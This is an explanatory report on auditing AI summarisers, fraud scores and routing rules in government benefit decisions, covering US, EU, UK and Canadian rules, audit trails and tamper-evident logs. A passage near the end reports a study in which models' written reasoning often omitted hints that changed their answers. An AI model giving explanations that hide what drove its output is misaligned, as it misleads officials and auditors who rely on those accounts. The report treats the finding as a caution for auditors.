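# Auditing AI systems that draft, score or route consequential government decisions

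## What do AI systems do in government decisions, and what is an audit of them?

Public agencies now use software in many decisions about who receives a benefit, who may stay in a country and whose tax return to check. An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision or produces something officials use in making one. It can be anything from a list of fixed rules to a machine-learning model. In Britain, such tools summarise asylum interviews for caseworkers, and in Australia an algorithm helps set the level of care that older people receive.

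An official usually still signs the result. This person, the accountable official, has the legal power to decide and must be able to justify using it. But the official did not produce the text or number behind the decision and may have no way to check it. An audit is one way to find out whether this arrangement works.

### One claim on its way to a signature

Helen Marsh, an invented claimant, is 54 and applies for a disability benefit after a spinal injury ends her warehouse job. Her file has 180 pages of forms, hospital letters, physiotherapy notes and payroll records.

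The office first runs the file through a system that writes a one-page summary. A draft is text that a system produces and an official relies on, which can be a summary like this one or a decision letter. Every line in the summary of Marsh's file is correct. It gives the diagnosis, the date of the operation and the surgeon's view that she could manage light work, but it omits a physiotherapist's note, deep in the file, that she cannot sit for longer than twenty minutes.

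Another system gives the claim a score, a number or category attached to a person or case. Here it is a number representing the risk that the claim contains a false statement. The developers built the model from old cases in which gaps in payroll records often went together with false claims. Marsh has a four-month gap because an employer went bankrupt and its records vanished, and her score lands just above the threshold, the cut-off at which the office treats a case differently. She has told the truth, so she is a false positive, a case wrongly flagged. In the same batch, a claim with an invented employer scores below the threshold and nobody looks at it again. This is a false negative, a case wrongly passed over. If the office lowers the threshold, it will catch more false claims but also flag more honest people, and raising it has the opposite effect.

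The next step is routing, which means sending a case to a particular queue, level of scrutiny or priority. Claims above the threshold go to a verification queue, where clerks ask for a year of bank statements within fourteen days. Decisions in this queue take five months instead of six weeks. The clerks' letter to Marsh arrives while she is in hospital, and she replies late.

In the fifth month an official opens the claim and sees the summary, the score and a note about the missed deadline. He has many other claims to finish that day. He reads the summary, looks up two pages of the file and signs a refusal.

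The AI systems affected Marsh's case even though none of them refused her anything. A fuller summary would have shown the official the twenty-minute limit, and a lower score would have spared her the deadline she missed. The signature on a decision doesn't by itself show whether a system had this kind of influence. One can test for it by changing the system's output, keeping the rest of the case the same, and asking whether this would change the result or the time and trouble the claimant went through to get it.

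Real offices use similar systems at each step. The Social Security Administration (2024), which runs disability benefits in the United States, lists a predictive model among its AI uses. The model identifies new applications that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that staff can handle them first, which benefits the applicants it selects. The agency is also using money from a federal modernisation fund to improve a tool that analyses medical records.

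*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 409 systems in the Canadian federal government's AI register by the support they give officials. Its informational, predictive and prescriptive groups correspond roughly to drafting, scoring and routing. One system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Another identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. The paper argues that summarising tools shift officials from interpreting evidence to verifying an interpretation they did not make. This is plausible but has not yet been shown in practice, because the study used the register's descriptions and did not observe officials at work.

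### What each type of software leaves to inspect

Fixed-rule software applies instructions written by a person, such as reducing a benefit once monthly income passes a certain amount. An auditor can compare the rule with the statute and run test cases, and the same inputs will give the same result every time. A rule can be easy to read and still be wrong, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic and raised false debts against benefit recipients.

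Nobody writes the rule in a statistical model. Machine-learning systems infer rules or procedures from data to try to predict a specified outcome, as *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, explains. An auditor can inspect the model's training data, its variables and their weights, the threshold, and the results on cases held back from training. A single score like Marsh's is hard to prove wrong because it expresses only a risk. An auditor needs a large set of claims with known outcomes to show whether the model flags too many people like her.

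Some statistical models are readable by design. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026), a literature review that has not passed peer review, includes linear models and decision trees in this group and contrasts them with more complex models, which analysts explain afterwards. The common methods for doing so estimate how much each variable contributed to a particular score. These estimates are approximate and may misstate what the model did. Even an accurate explanation does not justify a score. It can show that a payroll gap raised Marsh's score, but not whether a payroll gap is a fair reason to investigate her.

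A large language model is an AI system trained on text that generates new text in reply to a prompt. It contains no rule about disability benefits that an auditor could compare with the law, and the agency often rents it from a vendor and cannot look inside. That leaves the auditor with the prompt, the source file, the output, and the model's version and settings, if the office kept them. The same prompt may produce different text on another day. There is also no single correct summary to compare the output with, so somebody has to check it against the 180 pages, and omissions are harder to spot than false statements.

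*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, contrasts AI with older technology. Staff who get a strange answer from a database can trace the cause through the query. If an AI system recommends refusing someone a benefit, they may be unable to explain the reasoning or even reproduce it. The contrast is fair for language models and complex scoring models, but too strong for a short scorecard with published weights, which an official could work through by hand.

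Offices also combine these types of system. The router in Marsh's office is a fixed one-line rule that sends cases scoring above the threshold to verification. The score is statistical, and it could depend on dates that a language model extracted from scanned letters. Anyone who reads only the router's code will miss errors in the score or the dates.

### What makes an examination an audit

An audit is an examination of a system and its decisions against a stated standard, by someone able to report failure. INTOSAI's *ISSAI 100*, the basic standard of the international organisation of national audit offices, requires three parties (an auditor, a responsible party, and the intended users of the findings), a subject matter, and criteria for judging it. For algorithms, *Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) lists similar requirements: an object to examine, a way to observe how inputs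 relate to outputs, a standard, and an accountable actor who can explain or respond to a problem.

For a claim like Marsh's, an audit has to cover the whole path to the decision, including what the official had time to read. An auditor who examined each part of the system in Marsh's office separately could find that the summariser's sentences are accurate, the scoring model meets its accuracy target and the router follows its rule exactly, and the refusal would still stand. Rahman and colleagues found this pattern between institutions when they interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh about records that one office had issued and another would not accept. Each office often followed its own procedure, and the failure lay in the connection between them.

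The standard matters as much, because an audit that names none has little basis for reporting a failure. A model may meet the accuracy target in the vendor's contract and still breach equality law, or it may comply with both and still send people to a queue that the benefit statute doesn't provide for.

Someone must then respond to the audit's findings. The vendor can retrain the model, but only the agency can stop using it or reopen Marsh's claim. When outside researchers expose a serious fault, officials may have no duty to answer them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the office's 2021 framework for federal programmes. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions and procedures for each practice.

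Agencies and vendors use the word "audit" loosely, often for checks that answer narrower questions.

| Check | When it happens | What it could settle in Marsh's office |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Before launch or a major change | How often the scoring model errs on old claims with known outcomes |
| Monitoring in use | Continuously | Whether flags, delays or refusals are shifting |
| Review of one decision | After an appeal or a spot check | Whether Marsh qualifies for the benefit |
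| Audit of the whole system | At intervals, or after signs of trouble | Whether the office's way of deciding claims meets the stated standard, and who must correct it |

None of these can replace the others. A model that tested well can perform worse after launch, which GAO reports as one reason to monitor systems in use. Monitoring covers only what the agency chose to count. If the office never investigates a sample of claims below the threshold, its figures will contain no false negatives, and the model will look better than it is. An appeal may win Marsh her benefit but leave the payroll gap in the model for the next claimant whose employer went bankrupt. An audit could find the scoring model faulty without establishing whether Marsh was entitled to a benefit.

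### Why agencies adopt these systems, and why critics object

Agencies mostly cite backlogs as their reason for using AI. The Social Security Administration handles millions of disability claims a year through what the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) calls a "complex, multi-step determination process". The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* cites increasingly complex medical records and scarce staff. Das and colleagues found that recurring justifications in the Canadian register included reducing workload and managing backlogs. The UK Government also cites quick and accurate decisions and smaller backlogs.

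This is a serious argument because delay itself does harm, for example to a disabled person who waits months for a first payment. In the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, the Social Security Administration reports that it processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025, a tenth more than the year before, and that the average time for initial claims has fallen by almost 45 days since January 2025. Its commissioner credits better technology, federal-state partnerships and a drive for efficiency. These are the agency's own figures, and they do not separate the effect of AI from that of the other changes.

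Cost and consistency are also reasons to use these systems. Two officials may read Marsh's file and disagree, whereas a fixed scoring model gives the same score for the same inputs. Anyone assessing these systems should compare them with the human process they replace, including its errors.

Critics reply that consistency also spreads mistakes, because a bad variable affects every claim the model scores, while a careless official affects only one caseload. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* adds that historical data can reproduce past discrimination in new scores, that vendors' secrecy blocks scrutiny, and that responsibility is split among developers, agencies and supervisors so that nobody is clearly accountable.

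Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, goes further and doubts that the official's review protects anyone by itself. The reviewer often becomes involved only after others have chosen the objectives, data and trade-offs, and many bad outcomes occur when a system works as designed. He is chiefly concerned with systems that set their own intermediate goals, and his main example is a hypothetical city. Marsh's office is far simpler, but his point about the order of events still applies, because she had already missed the deadline by the time the official opened her claim.

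An agency and its critics can both be right about much of this: the backlog can be intolerable even if nobody has checked the model. In a given case, they disagree largely about facts, namely how often the system errs compared with how often officials erred without it, and whether anyone at the agency would notice the errors.

### How much governments use them

Official counts of algorithmic tools in government are growing. Britain requires central departments to publish records of these tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). There were 59 records in May 2025 (UK Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) and 125 by April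 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI website). Departments were publishing overdue records during that period, so the doubling doesn't show how fast use of the tools grew.

The Canadian government opened its register of AI systems in November 2025. It lists 409 systems at 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues counted 39% of the systems as in production and 44% as in development, and found that 86% served internal purposes. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026.

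The United States reports far more uses. Its 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611, of which 1,818 were in deployment or pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of the growth since 2024 differ because they start from different totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 1,757, while Brookings gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase was mainly due to a change in what the agency disclosed (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

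The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), also does not require agencies to list each use of off-the-shelf commercial AI unless it is high-impact. The number of uses is also a poor guide to how many people they affect. The Social Security Administration decides millions of claims but reported only about 33 uses, half of them in service delivery and benefits processing.

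The more relevant number for an auditor is the 445 uses classed as high-impact, the government's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

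## Which systems must be checked, and which escape the rules?

Most duties to test, document or monitor a system apply only if its output influences the decision enough, and governments set that threshold differently. The three systems that handled Helen Marsh's claim are good test cases for these thresholds: the summariser, the statistical fraud score and the one-line rule that sorts the queue.

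### The American test: "a principal basis"

The main American rule is memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to AI that federal agencies build, buy or use, except in national security systems. Its safeguards cover only high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as a person's rights, safety or access to public services.

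OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain listed purposes, including deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country. An agency that disagrees for a particular use must explain why in writing to its Chief AI Officer, the official in charge of its AI policy. The presumption is limited, because the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a listed process without meeting the definition of high-impact. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

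For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment. If the vendor won't share code or data, the agency can query the system and study its outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, risks and costs. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on it, and the person accepting the risk must sign it.
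3. Monitor the system for poor performance and unlawful effects.
4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI. None of the seven requires an auditor from outside the agency.

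Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-25-21 with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, to which Friedler had contributed. They found that M-25-21 gives less priority to bias and equity but keeps much of the earlier structure, including the duty to comply or stop. It also covers a similar range of systems, still including simple statistical models such as the logistic regressions that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks.

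Software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the memorandum, however much harm it does. The memorandum would probably not have covered the arithmetic behind Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

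### Europe's two tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Read literally, the article would let an office avoid this restriction by having an official sign every result.

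The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that escape in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

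The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to OQ because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't have the information. This reasoning may apply less strongly to a benefits office that scores its own claims, since the office holds both the score and the power to decide, which makes the gap smaller. But the Court also read "decision" broadly, to include acts that significantly affect a person, and a flag that delays a disability payment for months could qualify.

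The EU's AI Act instead starts from a list of high-risk uses. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, the list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The entry on benefits lacks the exception for detecting financial fraud that appears in the entry on credit scoring.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for someone else's assessment. The exemption does not cover profiling, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or behaviour, so it includes scoring an individual claimant for fraud.

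The European Commission's *Essential Services* applies these rules to systems much like those in Marsh's office. A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits official is exempt if it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports. AI that flags applications for a fraud investigation is high-risk even though a human takes over, because a flag can bring extra scrutiny, delay or refusal. AI that ranks benefit applications after assessing eligibility is also high-risk, but a tool that only identifies which office or official should handle an application is outside the category. The guidance is not final law, and the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was still out for consultation in May 2026.

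The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, still requires the provider of an exempt system to document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see that documentation.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties. As of early October 2026, they were due to start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that launches a fraud score before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have until August 2030.

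### Britain and Canada

Britain has rewritten Article 22 of its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

This test is harder to satisfy with a signature alone, but the Act also relaxes the rules for decisions that fail it. An organisation may now generally take solely automated decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to health data, which a disability claim like Marsh's is bound to contain. If an official is meaningfully involved, these duties don't apply, although the rest of data protection law does.

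Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions, including systems that follow fixed rules. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact, with brief and reversible effects) to Level IV (very high and irreversible impact). Higher levels carry stricter duties, such as outside peer review, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

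A system is therefore not exempt from the Canadian rules just because an official is involved in the process. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the department scores its own system and a low score means lighter requirements.

### Three systems under five tests

No court or regulator has ruled on these exact systems, so the entries show where each test most likely leads.

| Test | Summariser | Fraud score | Queue sorter |
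|---|---|---|---|
| US: principal basis | Covered if the official relies on the summary; outside if he decides from the file | Covered if the score is a principal basis for sending a claim to verification | The rule alone is not AI, but it relies on an AI score and is arguably covered with it |
| GDPR: solely automated | Probably outside if an official decides | Arguably covered if the office draws strongly on the score | Covered if the move to a slow queue is itself a significant decision |
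| EU AI Act: high-risk list | Exempt if the official must review the reports | High-risk | Likely high-risk as part of the flagging system; outside if it only picks a case handler |
| Britain: meaningful human involvement | Outside if the official is meaningfully involved in the decision | Same for the refusal; the flag may be a separate automated decision | Covered if the move is a significant decision and nobody is meaningfully involved |
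| Canada: impact level | Likely covered, as it assists the official's judgement | Covered | Covered, even as a fixed rule |

Summarisers escape the rules most easily, usually because someone is supposed to read the source documents. The official in Marsh's case looked up two of 180 pages, which makes the summary hard to treat as a mere aid under the American test. The European exemption depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so an office could buy a properly exempt tool and then use it in a way the provider didn't intend.

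Whether the British test and Article 22 cover the fraud score and the queue sorter may depend on when the decision was made. Marsh waited five months and missed a deadline before any official considered her claim. If an auditor counts only the refusal as a decision, the signature may appear to take both systems outside those rules. If the transfer to the verification queue also counts, then one decision was made without a human.

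Summarisers are also easy to miss in the American inventory, because OMB lets agencies report common tools collectively, including those that summarise long reports or write first drafts. An agency that decides its summariser is not high-impact may therefore avoid both the seven practices and a separate public entry.

### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

Federal agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the seven practices in place. Shortly after the deadline, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

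The Department of Veterans Affairs documented the most compliance, completing the risk-management entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retiring four others or moving them back to development. The Department of Labor also reported full compliance, but listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.

Other claims of compliance did not match the agencies' own inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in preparation and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to stop any system, but its inventory did not classify systems by risk.

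The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact. The agency's one deployed high-impact use still fell short of the requirements. The Department of Energy also reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so it no longer had to apply the seven practices to them. These changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about a person. Readers can judge that only from the agencies' reasons, and OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and its justification.

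The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security handles immigration cases and had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Without a response or an updated inventory, the public could not check whether the department's systems had safeguards.

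Agencies made almost no use of waivers. FedScoop described one, in which the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department didn't need that waiver, because it classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies also have more reason to reclassify a system than to use a waiver, because reclassification removes all seven practices and, unlike a waiver, needs no yearly recertification.

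Even a complete inventory entry proves little. OMB asks for free text in only one of the nine risk-management fields, the one on the system's potential impacts. For the other eight, the agency picks from a list of answers. One of those eight covers whether testing has taken place, but an auditor would need the test results themselves.

### Can an official's review take a system outside the rules?

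In August 2026, Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, gave agencies a more detailed argument for classifying a system as not high-impact. His memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), argues that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The memo covers only hiring and is not an official OMB determination, although his office consulted OMB. The same argument could easily be made about benefits or visas.

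Kupor argues that if an official checks a summary against the application and would reach the same result from the documents alone, the documents justify the decision and the summary only helped to find them. He does not claim that human oversight is enough by itself, a claim that would contradict M-25-21. His argument is sensible, because otherwise a search tool that found the decisive letter could count as high-impact, and agencies would use scarce testing effort on systems that don't change decisions.

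Kupor also makes it a condition that a summary point to the documents behind it and that the agency check the summary's accuracy by sampling. A score must be traceable to the agency's adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers. If nobody can review how the AI reached a score, the score is probably a principal basis for the decision, whether or not an official certifies it. If officials merely ratify the AI's outputs, Kupor says the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

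By that standard, Marsh's summary would be high-impact. The official did not review the file independently. If he had, he might have found the physiotherapist's note and reached a different decision.

The reasons an official gives for a decision can differ from what caused it. An official may cite only genuine documents and still have overlooked a page because the AI's summary left it out. M-25-21 also refers to "a principal basis", so a decision could have more than one, such as the record and the AI's summary of it.

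An agency classifies a system largely from a description of how staff will use it, which may differ from what they do. The procedure may require staff to review every file in full when their workload leaves time to read only two pages of each. Once the agency has decided that the system is not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the monitoring that might reveal the difference. Under Kupor's model wording, the agency commits to revisiting its decision if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as documented, but agencies don't have to use that wording.

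Studies of human reviewers give reason to doubt that such reviews catch errors. An auditor can at least check whether a review took place if the office logs which documents an official opened, for how long, and whether the result ever differed from the system's output. An agency that relies on human review to escape the high-impact rules should collect this data before it claims the exemption, for instance in a pilot, and continue afterwards.

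## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

An audit trail is the stored record from which someone can later reconstruct a particular decision. An auditor would need one to find out why the summary of Helen Marsh's file left out the physiotherapist's note, and whether the agency had approved the threshold that sent her to the verification queue. A log of the pages the official opened would show only how much of the file he looked at before refusing her claim.

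### One decision, field by field

The table shows such a record for Marsh's claim. Every entry also needs a timestamp and a shared case number, because the summariser, the scoring model and the case management software may keep separate logs.

| Field | In Marsh's record | Question it answers | What the office loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data and sources | The 180 pages and the payroll data, with the origin and date of each item | Was the information correct, and who supplied it? | It cannot tell a faulty model from faulty data |
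| Model and version | Exact versions of the summariser and the scoring model | Which other claims did the same version process? | It cannot find other people affected by the same fault |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | The full instructions, the text the summariser received and any guidance it looked up | Did the physiotherapist's note reach the summariser? | It cannot tell a bad instruction from a model error |
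| Settings | The level of randomness and the maximum length | Did a one-page limit squeeze out the note? | It cannot repeat the run under the same conditions |
| Raw output | The summary and score before anyone edited them | Did the system or a person introduce the error? | Later edits hide the system's mistakes |
| Threshold and routing rule | The cut-off in force that day and who approved it | Would the same score have sent her to verification a week earlier? | It cannot explain why the score had the effect it did |
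| What the official saw | The screens and pages he opened, with times | Did he review the evidence or only the summary? | His signature is the only sign of a review |
| Edits or override | Any change to the summary, score or queue, and who made it | Do officials ever depart from the system's output? | It cannot measure whether review changes results |
| Reasons | The official's own grounds and the pages that support them | Does the refusal rest on lawful grounds and real evidence? | Marsh has nothing specific to challenge |
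| Notices | The request for bank statements and the refusal, with dates and addresses | Did she have a fair chance to respond? | Her late reply looks like her own fault |

Many offices keep enough to replay a decision but too little to judge it. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) draws this distinction from work on fraud detection. With the inputs, the model version and the cut-off, an auditor could recompute Marsh's score and confirm that it was above the cut-off. Those records wouldn't show whether the payroll data was fit for this purpose or why the agency chose that cut-off.

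Solozobov gives the example of a payment that has a risk score of 0.72, passes because the review threshold is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator must determine whether the model scored it wrongly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment. The score and the rule are often stored in different subsystems that keep data for different periods, so one of the two records may already be gone. Solozobov's paper is a preprint that reasons about types of system and does not test any in the field. An office can easily check its own software for this problem by trying to fill in the table for a year-old refusal.

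The time an official spends on a file is the hardest field to interpret. A page can stay open while the official takes a phone call, and an experienced official may find the decisive letter in seconds. Solozobov accepts that logs alone cannot show whether a reviewer's intervention was real or ceremonial. Very short times are more informative, because an official cannot read a 180-page file in four minutes.

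### Recording the process around the decision

The record in the table begins when Marsh's claim arrives, but some causes of her refusal are older. Somebody decided to use payroll gaps as a sign of false claims, and somebody else bought the summariser. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process "reviewable" if its records let people examine all of it, including what the humans did. They divide the process into four stages:

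- **Commissioning** covers the purpose of the system, its impact assessment and its purchase. For Marsh's office, the records would include the minutes of the meeting that approved the fraud score and the contract with the vendor.
- **Model building** covers the collection and preparation of data, training and testing. An auditor would look here for the old cases behind the fraud score.
- **Decision-making** covers deployment, use and consequences, including most of the fields in the table and what happened to Marsh afterwards.
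- **Investigation** covers audits and disclosure, such as earlier complaints about the score and what the office did about them.

The approach comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly review how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the best one. For example, an official must consider all the relevant information and ignore what is irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check this without understanding how a model works internally. She can examine the factors the developers chose, the training data, the data entered for this claim and the output on which the official relied. In Marsh's case, she could ask why the office treated a payroll gap as relevant to honesty even though employers sometimes go bankrupt.

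Secrecy explains some missing records. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that protected its intellectual property. An agency can prevent this by writing a right to information into the contract. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system don't think to record something. Their framework reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because each organisation still decides which records are relevant.

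The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, had gaps of this kind. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the IRS select its workload. Four had no documentation of data quality testing and two had no impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21.

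IRS staff told the inspector that they had checked the data for five AI uses and found it suitable. They may well have done so, but for four of the five they had no test records that an outsider could check. The data's suitability is a real question because all five uses draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page includes advice not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers agreed better documentation would help but had not made it a priority.

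The IRS accepted both of the inspector's recommendations. It says it introduced standard data checks in July and will finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline in M-25-21. The five uses are a small part of the 225 the IRS had listed by December 2025, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes an earlier GAO finding that the IRS had not finished documenting models that choose tax returns for audit. In March 2026, GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory left out some of the agency's uses of AI. An auditor is unlikely to ask for the records of an unlisted system.

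### Why rerunning a language model is not enough

If Marsh appeals, the office could run her file through the summariser again, but it may get a different summary. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Two runs can therefore diverge at any point, and everything after that may differ too.

Even if an office turns the randomness off, so that the software always picks the most probable word, small differences may remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, the order of the additions affects the rounding, and on a busy server that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks. The vendor may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and a search tool that supplied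 it with policy guidance may now return a newer edition.

Reruns can also be abused. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that anyone who controls a randomised program can run it repeatedly until it gives the result they want, and that an honest official then finds it very hard to prove he did not do this. If Marsh's office keeps only the summary in the file, nobody can tell whether it was the first attempt or a later one.

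The office should store every output, including the ones it discards, and the exact text that went into the model. A link to a guidance document is not enough if the document can change. Kroll and colleagues consider saving a program's whole running environment so that an analyst can replay it, but call this unwieldy. For a benefit claim, the saved summary matters more than a perfect replay because the official relied on that text. A rerun is still useful for estimating how often the summariser leaves out the sitting limit.

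Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not fully explain the output, because it can omit things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

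Newer models have replaced both of these, so an office should not assume the same rates for its own system. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can omit what changed the answer. For example, a model's explanation for a high fraud risk might cite late paperwork when the payroll gap changed the result. An auditor gets better evidence by removing only the gap from the file and comparing the results over several runs. The written reasoning is still worth keeping because it may reveal a mistake such as a misread date, but it should be recorded with the system's outputs, not in the field for the official's reasons.

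### How to detect later changes to the record

A log is an ordinary computer file, so someone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations therefore restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to a separate system. As of July 2026, 16 of the 413 IRS systems with personal or tax data were still not sending logs to the agency's central monitoring tool, down from 53 of 389 a year earlier, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026*. These security logs help to detect intruders but would not explain why a model had selected a taxpayer.

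A separate system still leaves the office trusting whoever runs it. A hash chain reduces the need for that trust. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The chain works like this:

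1. The system logs the arrival of Marsh's claim as entry 1 and calculates its hash, h₁.
2. It logs her score as entry 2 and hashes that entry together with h₁, which gives h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁).
3. It treats each later entry in the same way, so that hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁) depends on every entry before it.
4. At the end of the day, the office sends the latest hash to an outside body, such as the national audit office.
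5. Years later, an auditor recalculates the chain from the stored entries. If someone has changed Marsh's score since that day, h₂ and all the hashes after it will differ, and the last one will not match the copy outside.

The copy outside the office is essential because, without it, someone who controls the log could change the score, recalculate all the later hashes and leave no visible break in the chain.

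A cryptographic commitment uses a hash to fix a secret in advance. Suppose the office wants to hide its fraud threshold because dishonest claimants could adjust their answers to stay below it. Before any claims arrive, the office combines the threshold with a long random number, hashes them together and publishes the hash. Without the random number, anyone could hash every possible threshold from 0 to 100 to find the match. The office later gives both numbers to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the hashes match, the auditor has the same threshold the office chose before it knew who would apply.

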